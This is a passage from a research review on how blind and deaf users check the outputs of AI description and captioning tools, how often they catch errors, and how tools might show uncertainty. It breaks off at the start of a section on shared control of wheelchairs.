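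Checking often takes disabled users much more effort. A sighted cook can check the app's answer with a three-second glance at the tin, so checking saves time if the app is wrong more than 2.5% of the time. For a blind cook who needs a minute to check, that threshold is 50%. If the app is wrong about one tin in ten, the sighted cook should check every tin, but the blind cook should check none, because checking 100 tins would take 100 minutes and save only 20. An experimenter who measured overreliance by counting accepted errors would still record 100% for the blind cook.

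Asking the app again can also be slow. In *Say It My Way*, 11 blind people recorded 418 interactions with Be My AI. A typical conversation took three turns and the longest took 21. The app's replies were more than ten times as long as the users' messages. Not all of those turns were checks, but a user who questions an answer has to listen to replies that long.

Accepting errors is rational here only because checking takes so long, and a better interface could make it faster. The blind cook still loses 20 minutes to wrong tins, while the sighted cook spends 5 minutes on glances. The argument also doesn't justify skipping checks on medicine. Even if calling a sighted person took an hour, it would be worthwhile at any error rate above about 0.6%. In *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (Sakib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one of the six blind and low-vision people interviewed made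 the same distinction, double-checking medicine but not caring whether a can held Coke or Pepsi.

Counting accepted errors gives a wrong can and a wrong dose of medicine equal weight. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), a computer simulation, instead uses regret to measure the loss from misplaced reliance. By the figures above, a thousand wrong cans add up to 2,000 lost minutes, a fifth of the loss from one wrong dose.

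### Where the rule is hard to apply

Users rarely know *p*, the chance that an output is wrong, but this matters less when an error would be either very serious or trivial. Taking a second photograph of a medicine label, for example, is worth the effort unless the app misreads fewer than 0.02% of them. A user would need about 15,000 correct readings in a row to be reasonably sure of that. Nobody has such a record, so medicine labels are worth checking however well the app has done so far.

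A good estimate of *p*, the probability that an output is wrong, matters most when an error would be moderately harmful. Suppose a wrong ingredient would waste 20 minutes, and a second photograph takes 1 minute and catches half of the errors. Checking then saves time on average only if *p* is above 10%. In the product test by Garg and colleagues, GPT-4.1's error rate was well below 10% for clean photographs and well above it for flawed ones, so a cook who can tell whether a photograph is flawed should check only when it is. Users who blame their own photograph for an error may be right in that case, but those who always do so will underestimate *p* whenever they think they have taken a good photograph.

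Errors also cluster. Suppose nine medicine labels in ten are easy, with an error rate of 0.1%, and the tenth is hard, with a rate of 9.1%. The average is still 1%, but calling a sighted person is now worthwhile only for the hard labels. A user who could tell which labels were hard could call about those and take a second photograph of each easy one. This user would make a tenth as many calls and do slightly better than by calling every time.

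Clustering also weakens some checks. If glare spoiled the first photograph of the medicine label, it may spoil the second too. If *d* falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the net value of the second photograph drops from 49 minutes to 9. Some participants in *The Decision to Verify* (2026) checked a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot, which may repeat its mistake.

AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, raise both *p* and *C*. A ten-step task has as many chances to go wrong as ten separate answers. Sakib and colleagues point out that an early error can go unnoticed through every later step, and that calling a volunteer doesn't help once the agent has sent the message or confirmed the purchase. The check therefore has to come before any step the user cannot undo.

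Repeated checks can tire people even when each one is quick. Ten one-minute checks a day take about 60 hours a year. Under the rule, the tenth check counts as no more trouble than the first, so following it can mean more checking than anyone would keep up. A user with limited energy should prioritize the checks with the highest net value. *Alignment Debt* (2025) notes that researchers have studied the cumulative burden of routine checks less than checking in fields such as medicine and law, so there is little evidence on how quickly people tire.

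Calling a sighted person takes ten minutes, and the user may also feel like a burden or not want a neighbour to know which medicine they take. By the figures above, the call is worth 36 minutes more than a second photograph. A user who would accept more than 36 minutes of trouble to keep the medicine private is better off with the photograph, even though it misses ten times as many errors.

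## How users check outputs and how many errors they catch

Whether a check is worth making depends partly on the share of errors it catches. The examples so far used assumed values for this share. Researchers know a good deal about how blind people check AI outputs, but much less about how well those checks work.

Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account of how users check outputs in *Misfitting With AI*. They interviewed 26 blind people in the United States who used visual description tools daily or weekly. Before the interview, participants sent in examples of outputs they felt sure or unsure about. Only seven used Be My AI, so most of their experience came from older tools. Every method the participants described compares the tool's answer with other evidence, and the comparison can expose a mistake only if that evidence doesn't contain the same mistake.

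### What each kind of check can reveal

Taking another photograph is one of the simplest checks. One person interviewed by Sakib and colleagues takes three or four pictures from different angles, and believes the tool if it answers "bottle" three times. Retaking helps most when the first picture left something out. Participants in *Say It My Way* often took pictures of packaging in which the text they needed was missing or illegible, and further photographs solved 66% of these cases. But a new photograph doesn't expose a mistake that the model makes from every angle. If it mistakes a can of Diet Coke for Coca-Cola because the cans look alike, it can give the same wrong answer three times. Conflicting answers are more informative, because at least one must be wrong.

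Users can also test a tool on something they already know. One of Alharbi's participants photographed the shelves of a familiar bar, and Be My AI listed brands that the bar didn't sell. The participant learned that the tool may fill gaps with plausible inventions, but users can't tell from such a test whether any later answer is right. What they learn from one kind of material may also not apply to another. Alharbi and colleagues cite estimates that commercial text recognition is 99% accurate on printed English but less than 75% accurate on printed Arabic. Another participant tried to read a Quran that had Arabic and English side by side, and the app failed to capture even the English, which users could not have predicted from tests on English text alone.

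Users also check whether an answer makes sense. A participant who heard "Heetos" knew that the packet said Cheetos. Someone in *Say It My Way* heard that a bag of salad had expired in February 2024 and knew it couldn't be that old. Believable errors are much harder to catch this way. One app read "10/01" on a work document as October 1st when the date was January 10th. Participants in *Say It My Way* also accepted some wrong readings of microwave panels and washing machine knobs, which they had no easy way to verify. *More Than Just Access* points out that people often turn to AI because they have no other source, so they have little to check its answers against.

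Believability also affects whether people check at all. *I look at it as the king of knowledge*, based on interviews with 19 blind people, lists four considerations in that decision: how believable the information is, the context, the stakes and how easy the information is to verify. A believable error is therefore less likely to prompt a check.

Touch, sound and smell don't depend on the camera, so a bad photograph doesn't affect them. One of Alharbi's participants shakes cans to tell beans from corn. Another felt a package that the app had described as possibly an ice pop or an ice cream bar, and recognised corn on the cob. These senses can identify the kind of object, but they are little help with print. Two strengths of the same tablet can feel identical, and an expiry date usually has no texture. Smell might distinguish two jars of herbs once they are open, but neither smell nor touch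 helps with a distant object.

Comparing apps doesn't always give users a reliable answer. One participant photographed a room and got "clock" from one app and "hat" from another, and still didn't know what was there. Agreement can be worse than disagreement because it may falsely reassure users. In *I'm Always a Little Skeptical of It*, Perera, Ananthanarayan and colleagues (2026) studied 12 blind people who used AI tools such as ChatGPT to work on spreadsheets. Nine of them asked one model to check another's output. The models sometimes agreed on a wrong answer, because different models tend to make similar mistakes.

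Users get a stronger check when they compare the AI's output with a different kind of source. One of Sakib's interviewees scans the barcode on a can and compares the database entry with the AI's description. One of Alharbi's participants checked an office extension number by dialling it, and reached the school counsellor. Barcode lookups can fail, though. The same participant described spending about six minutes finding the barcode on a product from a Mexican shop, which the app then didn't recognise.

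Users can easily ask follow-up questions, but the replies are hard to interpret. When one of Sakib's interviewees asked whether a shirt was really red, the tool replied with an apology and changed its answer to maroon. The change shows that the tool was unreliable about the colour, but not that the shirt was maroon. Be My AI, in contrast, kept describing a participant's white cane as a hiking pole after the participant asked whether it was a white cane. Users do better to ask about a detail they can check independently, such as the shape of a bottle.

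Some of Perera's participants asked the model to explain its reasoning, or started a new chat so that its first answer would not influence the second. The model's reasoning made 10 of the 12 more confident, but confidence helps only if it is higher for correct answers. *I look at it as the king of knowledge* found that people wrongly assumed correcting a tool in the chat would improve its future answers.

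Some errors appear only when the user acts on the answer. In *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), blind people who asked AI for technical help had to carry out each step, listen to their screen reader, and sometimes undo the step to make sure nothing had broken. A bad instruction could disrupt the accessibility settings they needed to repair the damage. In *Lost in Instructions* (Padma Reddy, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026), blind people tried to assemble, operate and troubleshoot household products with AI-rewritten instructions. Nobody finished a task independently, and participants got fewer than half of the steps right. An early mistake in assembly may not show until a later part doesn't fit, so trial and error is a reasonable check only for steps the user can reverse.

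A sighted person can catch errors that none of these methods would reveal, and can notice what a description leaves out. One of Alharbi's participants learned by checking with a sighted partner that text recognition did badly on colourful packaging. All but one of Perera's participants said they would seek sighted help for visual tasks. But people may not want to show someone the documents that most need checking. Hanuschock and Silverman report that in the American Foundation for the Blind survey, 60% of description users would prefer AI to a human reader for sensitive information if the tool did not save or share the images. If the tool shared the images with a technology company, only 17% of disabled users would prefer AI.

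### How many errors people catch

In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) measured how well such checks work. They sent equipment and 15 products, including look-alikes such as Coke and Diet Coke, to the homes of 12 blind and low-vision people. After hearing a list of the products, participants picked one up, photographed it, heard the app's label and judged whether the label was right. They did this twice for each product. The app was right 76% of the time.

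| Average number of labels per person | Participant accepted the label | Participant rejected the label |
|---|---|---|
| App was right | 21.8 | 0.8 |
| App was wrong | 3.7 | 3.2 |

On average, participants caught 49% of the errors, though this varied widely between people. Their judgement reduced the share of wrong labels from almost a quarter of all labels to about one in seven of those they accepted. They also rejected very few correct labels.

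Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. They were certain or very certain about 90% of the correct labels they accepted and 84% of the wrong ones. Eight of the 12 disagreed that errors were hard to identify, although they had missed about half of them.

People might catch more or fewer errors in daily life than in the study. The participants knew which 15 products were possible and were looking for errors, which would have made errors easier to catch, but the look-alike products would have made them harder to catch. The app also used an older recognition model that gave only a short label. Current tools give long descriptions, which contain more clues to compare but also more details that could be wrong.

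Perera and colleagues found a similar result with newer tools. In sessions of about two hours, participants used the AI tool and screen reader of their choice to either analyse inflation data for 162 countries or edit a marksheet for 100 students. All of them checked the AI's work and said they never fully trusted it. The researchers observed 18 errors. Fifteen of these occurred in visual tasks and included missing charts, incorrect data points and wrong colours, and participants missed about half of these visual errors.

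"About half" is a rough figure because there were so few errors, but it suggests that scepticism is not enough when the available checks cannot reveal the mistake. Participants also tended to trust tools that were more accessible or had a better reputation, though neither quality guarantees a correct chart.

### Why practice may not teach calibration

Hong and Kacorri's participants caught 51% of the errors on their first attempt and 46% on their second, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They decided faster the second time, in 4.2 seconds instead of 6.8. They also became less certain, partly because the app sometimes gave the same product a different label. A second attempt in the same session is a weak test of long-term learning, and Hong and Kacorri recommend studying people over several sessions.

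Practice alone may still not be enough, because users get no feedback from errors they don't notice. Suppose an app gets 20% of its answers wrong and its user notices half of the errors. After 1,000 answers, the user will have noticed about 100 errors and will think the error rate is 10%. Another 1,000 answers would make the user more confident in that estimate without making it more accurate. If checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 15%, this user will skip checks they should make.

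The errors that users notice also tend to be the obvious ones, so users can come to believe that errors are easy to spot. Hong and Kacorri's interviews fit this pattern. Participants described 20 cases of a person using a particular app. In six, the person reported never encountering a misrecognition, and in nine, the person never verified the output. Some of those people may have had good reason to trust the app for their purposes, but someone who never verifies the output cannot tell a reliable app from one that makes plausible errors.

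Some tasks provide feedback. One participant realised the app was wrong when it identified two different cans of sparkling water as apricot. Users can also create feedback by asking a sighted person to review a random sample of past answers, together with the photographs. The sample should include answers that seemed right, because reviewing only the suspicious ones would miss plausible errors. Users need to repeat this review from time to time because the capabilities of AI tools constantly change, which *Everyday Uncertainty* (Tang et al., 2025) identifies as a challenge for blind users.

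### Blaming the photograph

Even when users notice an error, they may blame themselves. One of Sakib's interviewees explained mistakes as "garbage in, garbage out", meaning that the tool could not identify an object if the lighting or distance was wrong. One of Alharbi's participants wondered whether their "picture taking skills" had caused the inaccuracy. In a case that didn't involve photography, a participant in *Finding the Signal in the Noise* followed wrong instructions two or three times, thinking they might have missed something.

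Users who blame the photograph are often partly right. If the products were otherwise equally difficult, flaws in the image accounted for about 94% of GPT-4.1's failures on flawed photographs in the product test by Garg and colleagues. But the test included only photographs that most people could make out, so a sighted helper could probably have read many of the ones the model got wrong. A bad photograph also doesn't explain why a tool gives a confident answer when it could ask for another picture.

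What users blame for an error affects what they do next. A user who blames the photograph will take another one, which is sensible if the label was out of frame but wastes time if the model cannot read that kind of label. The user may also keep trusting the tool with pill bottles when they should stop. Sakib and colleagues argue that self-blame makes users less likely to scrutinize the model. To find out whether the photograph is at fault, the user can show it to a sighted person. If that person can read the label easily, the photograph is good enough.

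Tools could make the cause of a problem clearer. Hong and Kacorri's app returned "Don't know" when its confidence was low, and participants, none of whom had expertise in machine learning, usually responded by rotating the product to show another side. Guidance on aiming the camera can be harder to follow. Seeing AI announces which edges of a document are visible, but Alharbi's participants had to work out which way to move the phone and how far.

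### Trust ratings and measured accuracy

Three reports from diary studies roughly show how trust has changed as the models improved. In *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (2024), participants gave relatively low ratings for trust and satisfaction to the older captioning model, which scored 32% for accuracy. In *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (2025), participants using a newer kind of model rated their trust 3.75 out of 5 and their satisfaction 4.15. The later study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found almost the same level of trust in GPT-4o, whose first descriptions scored 91.8% on a different measure of accuracy. The last two reports come from the same line of research and may share some data, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

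Trust therefore rose with accuracy, which suggests that users can tell a much better tool from a much worse one. It doesn't show that they trust the better one by the right amount. Participants could only account for the errors they noticed. If they noticed half of GPT-4o's wrong answers to their questions, as in Hong and Kacorri's study, its error rate would have seemed about 11% instead of 22%.

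Some people also distrusted answers in general, largely regardless of the particular answer. One participant in the 2025 report "never fully trusted the app", partly because they thought human descriptions were nearly always more accurate. Such a person might give a correct answer and a wrong one the same rating. A better test of calibration would compare users' trust in correct answers with their trust in wrong ones. Hong and Kacorri's figures on certainty come close to this comparison and show little difference.

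### What the American Foundation for the Blind survey found

The American Foundation for the Blind survey, described in *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026), covers far more people but relies on what they noticed and remembered. Between 1 July and 15 October 2025, 1,735 US adults who used AI at least occasionally completed it online, by phone or in American Sign Language. Of these, 1,070 had a disability or health condition and 665 did not. More than 15 disability organisations helped develop the questions. The respondents were unusually well educated, with 72% holding at least a bachelor's degree, so the results may not represent disabled people in general.

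Most users thought the tools were fairly accurate. Among users of visual descriptions, 8% rated them extremely accurate, 57% mostly accurate and 29% somewhat accurate. Ratings for captions were lower, at 4%, 53% and 42% respectively.

The survey also asked whether a mistake had ever hurt users or made their lives harder. This wording covers inconvenience as well as serious injury.

| Tool | Group | Users who reported a harmful mistake |
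|---|---|---|
| Visual descriptions | Blind and low-vision | 61 of 290 (21%) |
| Visual descriptions | Sighted, with or without another disability | 29 of 332 (9%) |
| Captions | Deaf and hard-of-hearing | 13 of 54 (24%) |
| Captions | Hearing, with another disability | 57 of 473 (12%) |
| Captions | Nondisabled | 14 of 315 (4%) |

Hanuschock and Silverman report 15% for hearing people with another disability, but 57 of 473 is 12%. The figure for deaf and hard-of-hearing users, 13 of 54, is imprecise because the group is small. Even in a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true rate between about 15% and 37%.

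Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that blind and deaf users suffer more harm because they use the tools for more serious tasks and are less able to verify outputs. These users also use the tools much more often. About 51% of blind and low-vision users got visual descriptions at least once a day, compared with 9% of sighted users. If daily users ask for a description seven times a week, weekly users once a week, and everyone else once a month, blind and low-vision users use descriptions almost four times as often as sighted users. If every use carried the same risk, about 29% of blind and low-vision users would have experienced harm, more than the 21% who reported it.

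The same calculation for captions predicts that about 19% of deaf and hard-of-hearing users would have experienced harm, which is within the margin of error of the reported 24%. Frequent use alone could therefore explain both gaps, but blind users may also be more careful with each answer, or may never find out about some of the harm.

### Why disabled users rated descriptions higher but captions lower

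Disabled users were more likely than nondisabled users to call visual descriptions mostly accurate (59% against 52%), but less likely to say the same of captions (50% against 59%). Silverman and colleagues infer that disabled people are better at detecting errors in captions than in visual descriptions.

Missed errors could explain the ratings of visual descriptions, since a blind person who misses half of the errors will overestimate a tool's accuracy. But blind people's photographs are more often flawed, and they more often use the tools for medical and financial documents, which might be expected to lower their ratings. They may also rate the tools more generously because their alternative is often no description at all. The seven-point gap is small enough that it could be due to chance.

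Error detection is a less convincing explanation for the caption ratings. Hearing people can compare captions with the speech, so they should notice more errors than deaf people and give lower ratings. About 90% of the disabled caption users could hear, so the comparison is weak evidence about deafness. The stakes may matter more, because a person who needs captions to follow a conversation will mind a missing word more than someone who reads them as a backup. This might also explain why hearing people with another disability reported harm three times as often as nondisabled people.

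Deaf and hard-of-hearing people also use captions in more demanding situations. In the survey, 70% of them used captions in video meetings, compared with 48% of hearing users, and they were especially likely to use them for face-to-face conversations and live events. These settings are more likely than recorded videos to have background noise and overlapping voices. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to show all the groups the same captions, with known errors, and compare their ratings and the number of errors each group caught.

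### How deaf people detect errors

Some caption errors are obvious to someone who knows the speaker. One survey respondent saw a racial slur in the captions of a colleague's speech and knew she had not said it. Missing words can be harder to notice because the sentence may still read normally. Another respondent wrote that one skipped word "almost killed my dog". A blind person can retake a photograph, but a deaf person in a live conversation has to ask the speaker to repeat something, and will know to ask only if they suspect an error.

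Alharbi and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues of a related tool, systems that alert deaf and hard-of-hearing people to sounds. Users detected false alerts by checking with hearing people they trusted. A hearing companion, like a sighted helper, can check the output against the original, but may not be there when the alert arrives.

Hong and Kacorri cite an earlier speech recognition study in which 12 blind and 12 sighted participants missed more than half of the errors when they had no visual cues. Deaf readers can see the text but may not hear the speech. They might be better at catching some errors, because a wrong word that sounds right when read aloud can look wrong on the screen. Neither study measured how many caption errors deaf readers catch.

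## Showing users how uncertain an output is

Blind users miss about half of the errors they look for, so a tool would help them by showing which of its outputs are doubtful. They could then check only those. The table shows what different designs might produce for a photograph of a medicine box with a blurred dose.

| Design | Example of an output | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged wording | "The dose may be 200 mg." | Hedges accompany wrong answers more often than right ones |
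| Numerical confidence | "200 mg, 70% sure." | About 70% of the answers marked 70% are right |
| Declining to answer | "The dose is too blurred to read." | The model can detect that it lacks the information |
| Several answers | Three descriptions, two with 200 mg and one with 100 mg | The descriptions contain different mistakes |
| Summary of differences | "All name ibuprofen. They differ on the dose." | The descriptions contain different mistakes, and the summary reports them correctly |
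| Prompt to retake | "Hold the phone further away and try again." | The photograph is at fault, and the user can follow the advice |
| Handover to a person | "Send this picture to a volunteer?" | Someone is available, and the user is willing to show them the picture |

### Hedges and percentages

Early research on wording looked at short captions for pictures on social media. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) first watched six blind Twitter users go through 14 tweets with captions from Microsoft's software. Participants tended to believe the captions, even though each one stated how confident the software was and the researchers had warned that some would be wrong. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton wrote that some might say "our best days are behind us". The picture showed Clinton walking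 on stage, but the caption, which stated low confidence, described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant reconciled the caption with the tweet by imagining an older skateboarder, and said she would probably have retweeted it. She had earlier claimed to trust captions only 50% and to check photos with her daughter before sharing them.

The researchers then tested four wordings online with 100 blind and visually impaired people. Each person got the same wording throughout. One wording gave the chance of being right ("There's an 80% chance that's a cat") and another gave the chance of being wrong ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's a cat"). The other two conveyed the same chances without numbers.

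People who got the negative wording trusted captions that did not fit the tweet slightly less (1.8 against 2.0 on a three-point scale) and found them less helpful for understanding the image (3.4 against 3.8 out of 5). They found captions that did fit more helpful (4.0 against 3.8). Numbers and words worked equally well, and no wording changed how much people trusted the captions overall.

MacLeod and colleagues recommend the negative wording, but its effects were small. A caption can also fit a tweet without being accurate. The caption "A bear is swimming in the water" fitted a tweet that asked for wildlife photographs, but the picture showed two otters. The percentages could also mislead. The software gave a caption about a horse in a green field a 98% chance of being correct, but the picture showed an alligator on a golf course. The negative wording therefore put the chance of error at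 only 2%.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

Language models build answers from tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assign each possible token a probability. A developer can turn these probabilities into a confidence figure or ask the model separately how likely its answer is to be right. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared such figures for 554 moves that GPT-4.1 made in a puzzle. The raw probabilities overstated how often the moves were right. The figure the model gave when asked separately was the best overall at distinguishing right moves from wrong ones and matching the actual accuracy.

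A single confidence figure is less useful for a long description, which may get the product right and the dose wrong. Captions avoid this problem because speech recognition can give each word its own score. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) tested these scores for nine systems on 90 English recordings in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*. Even with the best cut-off score for each recording, only about half of the words marked as doubtful were wrong, and about half of the errors went unmarked. At the rates for OpenAI's Whisper, a passage with 12 wrong words would have six or seven of them marked, along with about seven correct words. Words that the captions leave out can't be marked because they have no score.

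In the same study, 36 hearing people corrected German transcripts as they listened. They removed 47% of the errors when the transcripts had no marks and 48% when they did. When a stricter cut-off marked 13% to 21% of the words, they removed 45%. None of these differences was statistically significant.

Deaf readers might benefit more from the marks because they can use them differently. *Tailored Real-time AR Captioning Interface for Enhancing Learning Experience* (2025) describes captions on augmented-reality glasses for deaf and hard-of-hearing students in Sri Lanka. One student who helped with the design wanted to know which words were doubtful in order to lip-read those instead. When 24 students aged 13 to 19 compared five designs, a wavy red underline came first and an emoticon a close second. The students found every kind of mark more distracting than none. The comparison relied on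 ratings, so it doesn't show whether the marks helped students understand the lesson.

### Declining, retaking and handing over

A confidence figure leaves the user to decide whether to act, while a refusal takes that decision away. Let *q* be the chance that an answer is right, *C* the cost of acting on a wrong one, and *R* the cost of getting the information another way. For a user who will act without checking, an answer is better than a refusal when (1 − *q*) × *C* is less than *R*, which means

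q > 1 − R / C

The confidence an app needs before it answers should depend on the question. In the earlier soup example, scanning the barcode takes 1 minute and opening the wrong tin is as bad as losing 2 minutes, so the app should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. For medicine, calling a sighted person takes 10 minutes and a wrong dose is as bad as losing 10,000 minutes. If the sighted person is always right, the app should answer only when it is more than 99.9% likely to be right. With a single cut-off of 90%, the app would withhold many useful answers about soup and still give dangerous ones about medicine.

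Models often fail to decline to answer when they should, and the wording of the refusal option can affect how often they decline. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested five small models on images degraded by fog or murky water. In thick fog, one model chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" for 85% of questions, but only 53% when the option was "I don't know" instead. Two others chose each wording about equally often. Another model chose the longer wording for 96% of questions about clear images, so developers need to test refusals on clear images too.

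A refusal is more useful if it tells the user what to do next. *Lost in Contrast* (2026) separates cases where the model cannot recognise what is in the picture from cases where the picture does not contain the information. Retaking the picture helps only in the second case. *From Knowing to Abstaining* scores the explanation as well as the refusal, and counts the explanation as correct only if it identifies the missing visual evidence. For a photo of a medicine package, "The dose is on the side facing away" would count as correct if it were true.

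*Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People* (2025) includes instructions that allow a chat assistant to ask for a new picture from a different angle. But an assistant that can ask for a new picture may not give useful advice on taking one. For example, *Say It My Way* found that Be My AI offered little or no guidance on using the camera. Garg and colleagues cite a study of 265 photographs of medicine packaging from the VizWiz collection, only 46% of which were legible. For the rest, a specific request such as "turn the box to the left" would be safer than a guess.

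If the photograph is good and the model still cannot read it, the app could offer to send the picture to a person. Half of the people Garg and colleagues surveyed already used remote sighted help to identify products at least once a week. Users generally have to realise for themselves when they need this help. One person Sakib and colleagues interviewed calls a volunteer about documents or money when the AI "is acting weird", but a believable wrong answer does not seem weird. An automatic offer could catch some of these cases, though the app should ask before sharing a private document.

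### Comparing several descriptions

*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) is the most detailed test of showing blind users the differences between AI-generated image descriptions. The test used nine difficult images, six from VizWiz and three from Reddit. Three involved tasks that models do badly, such as reading a map; three were of poor quality; and three called for subjective judgements. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, each described every image three times.

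Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, split the nine descriptions into small factual claims and grouped the claims about the same thing. It then wrote a combined description that joined conflicting claims with "or", as in "a marble or glass table". From this it summarized where the models' descriptions agreed, where they disagreed and what only one model included.

Fifteen blind and low-vision people, all experienced users of such tools, had up to four minutes per image to point out unreliable claims. They got a single description for three of the images, a list of all nine descriptions for another three, and the summary with the combined description for the rest. The list increased the average number of claims they flagged per image from 0.53 to 2.24, and the summary increased it to 2.62. Chen and colleagues sorted the flags as shown below, where each column covers 45 attempts, three by each participant.

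| Type of flag | Single description | List of nine | Summary and combined description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claim, rightly flagged | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative claim, rightly flagged | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| False alarm | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Opinion | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Irrelevant comment | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 101 | 118 |

Excluding opinions and irrelevant comments, participants were right about 18 of 23 flagged claims (78%) with a single description, 69 of 86 (80%) with the list and 91 of 104 (88%) with the summary. They flagged more claims with the list and the summary without becoming less accurate. The number of false alarms still rose, partly because participants were suspicious of details that only one model mentioned. One participant flagged a correct statement about Romania on a map because other descriptions left it out.

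Correctly flagged claims rose fivefold, from 18 to 91, but the share of errors that participants caught may have risen much less, because nine descriptions contain more wrong claims than one. The table does not count the errors that participants missed. To measure the share caught, the researchers would have to count every wrong claim in each display.

When participants in the study had only one description and nothing to compare it with, they made 13 of their 24 flags because it lacked detail and five because its wording was tentative. One participant considered a description of a chart very reliable because it contained no "perhaps", although it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues recommend qualifying language instead of definitive claims. But if a model hedges about some things and is wrong about others, users may trust the incorrect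 parts more.

### Lower trust and better calibration

Participants also rated how reliable the descriptions seemed, giving an average of 5.78 out of 7 to a single description, 4.76 to the list and 3.93 to the summary. Some drop was reasonable, because Chen and colleagues had chosen images that models were likely to get wrong or disagree about. But the drop alone doesn't show that people became better calibrated. The summary would have had the same average if it had lowered every rating by 1.85 points, making people doubt even correct descriptions of clear images.

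Testing easy images as well as hard ones could show whether the summary improves calibration or only makes people more suspicious. If it improves calibration, ratings should fall for the hard images and stay high for the easy ones. An equal fall for both would mean that people had only become more suspicious.

Including easy images would also give a more realistic estimate of false alarms, which make up more of the flags when errors are rare, as with the cane sensor described earlier. If a user flags half of all wrong claims and 5% of correct ones, 87% of the flags are right when 40 in 100 claims are wrong, but only 17% are right when two in 100 are wrong. The 88% from the study's difficult images may therefore be much too high for everyday photographs.

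The design of *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of AI that classifies skin lesions, could be adapted for this. Each participant judged 15 cases from one of five sets, and the researchers compared these judgements with the AI's performance on those cases. They paid a bonus for accurate estimates of quality, so participants had no reason to overstate or understate their trust.

### When the models share an error

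Comparing descriptions helps only when they differ. It works well when models have to guess, because they often guess differently. Of the 91 claims that participants rightly flagged using the summary, 49 came from the three poor-quality images. But if every model mistakes one product for a similar one, the summary lists the mistake under "agreements". One participant said she felt "pretty secure" about the points on which the models agreed.

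Different models often make the same errors in other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. This rate may not apply to open-ended descriptions, which can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer.

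A rate like that would seriously weaken the method. Suppose one model misreads ten labels in 100, and a second model misreads five of those ten. If they give the same wrong reading for three of the five, comparing them can expose at most seven of the first model's ten errors.

How often two models make the same mistake depends heavily on which models are paired. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared four pairs of models on difficult science questions. When at least one model was wrong, one pair gave the same wrong answer 46.5% of the time and another 2.1%. Developers should therefore test combinations of models on blind people's photographs and choose models that share few errors.

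Displays should also make clear what an agreement percentage measures. In one setting, the prototype by Chen and colleagues can describe a table top as "marble (56%)" because five of nine descriptions mentioned marble. A user could easily read this as a 56% chance that the table top is marble, but it is only the share of descriptions that mention marble, and each model produced three of the nine.

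### Time, effort and preference

Thirteen of the 15 participants complained that the list gave too much information. A screen reader reads one description after another, so participants had to remember the earlier ones to notice a difference. The summary was shorter, but some people found the combined description overwhelming. The extra listening is easiest to justify when an error would be serious. Of the 18 images participants chose to try themselves, 14 involved high stakes, such as health care or the path of a tornado.

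People may like designs less when those designs reduce overreliance. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI was right about that ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, and one version of this design added a percentage when the AI was unsure. Others had to either decide first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

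When the AI was wrong, the designs that slowed people down reduced the share who chose its wrong ingredient from 64% to 48%. Showing the percentage made no significant difference. Even with those designs, people picked the right ingredient only 27% of the time in these cases, compared with 49% for people who had no AI.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the evidence for this is mixed. Participants found these slower designs significantly more complex, but the differences in trust and in willingness to use them could have been due to chance. Across the study, higher ratings for trust and preference were associated with worse performance when the AI was wrong.

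In Chen and colleagues' study, by contrast, 14 of the 15 participants preferred variations to a single description, and 11 ranked the summary first, although it lowered their confidence in the descriptions. One likely reason is that the summary gave them new evidence, while a 30-second wait only gave people time to think. That time is useful to someone who can look at the meal, but a blind person waiting for a description has nothing to examine.

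The participants had also just spent an hour looking for errors, a task that the summary made easier. They might be less keen on the summary when they just want to know which tin is the soup. A trial in daily life could offer the summary as an option after a short description and record how often people open it, for which tasks, and whether they still use it after a month.

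## Dividing control between the user and a wheelchair or robotic arm

When a wheelchair steers itself, an error is already affecting its movement by the time the user notices, whereas a blind person can check a doubtful description before acting on it. Checking the wheelchair's steering therefore means watching the movement and being able to override it in time.

The time a user has to intervene depends on the chair's speed and braking. *Effects of deceleration profiles and driving speed on usability and user perception*, which tested an autonomous wheelchair on 20 able-bodied people in their twenties, recommends driving at about 5 km/h indoors and braking at 0.4 to 0.6 m/s². A chair braking at 0.5 m/s² from that speed takes 1.9 metres to stop, so a user who notices a wrong turn one metre from a wall is too late for a gentle stop. With the same braking from 0.3 m/s (about 1 km/h), the chair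 stops in 9 cm.

Wheelchair users have an advantage over someone who cannot see a label because they can usually see where the chair is heading. They also know where they want to go, which the machine can only estimate.

### From manual driving to full autonomy

| Arrangement | What happens near a door frame | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
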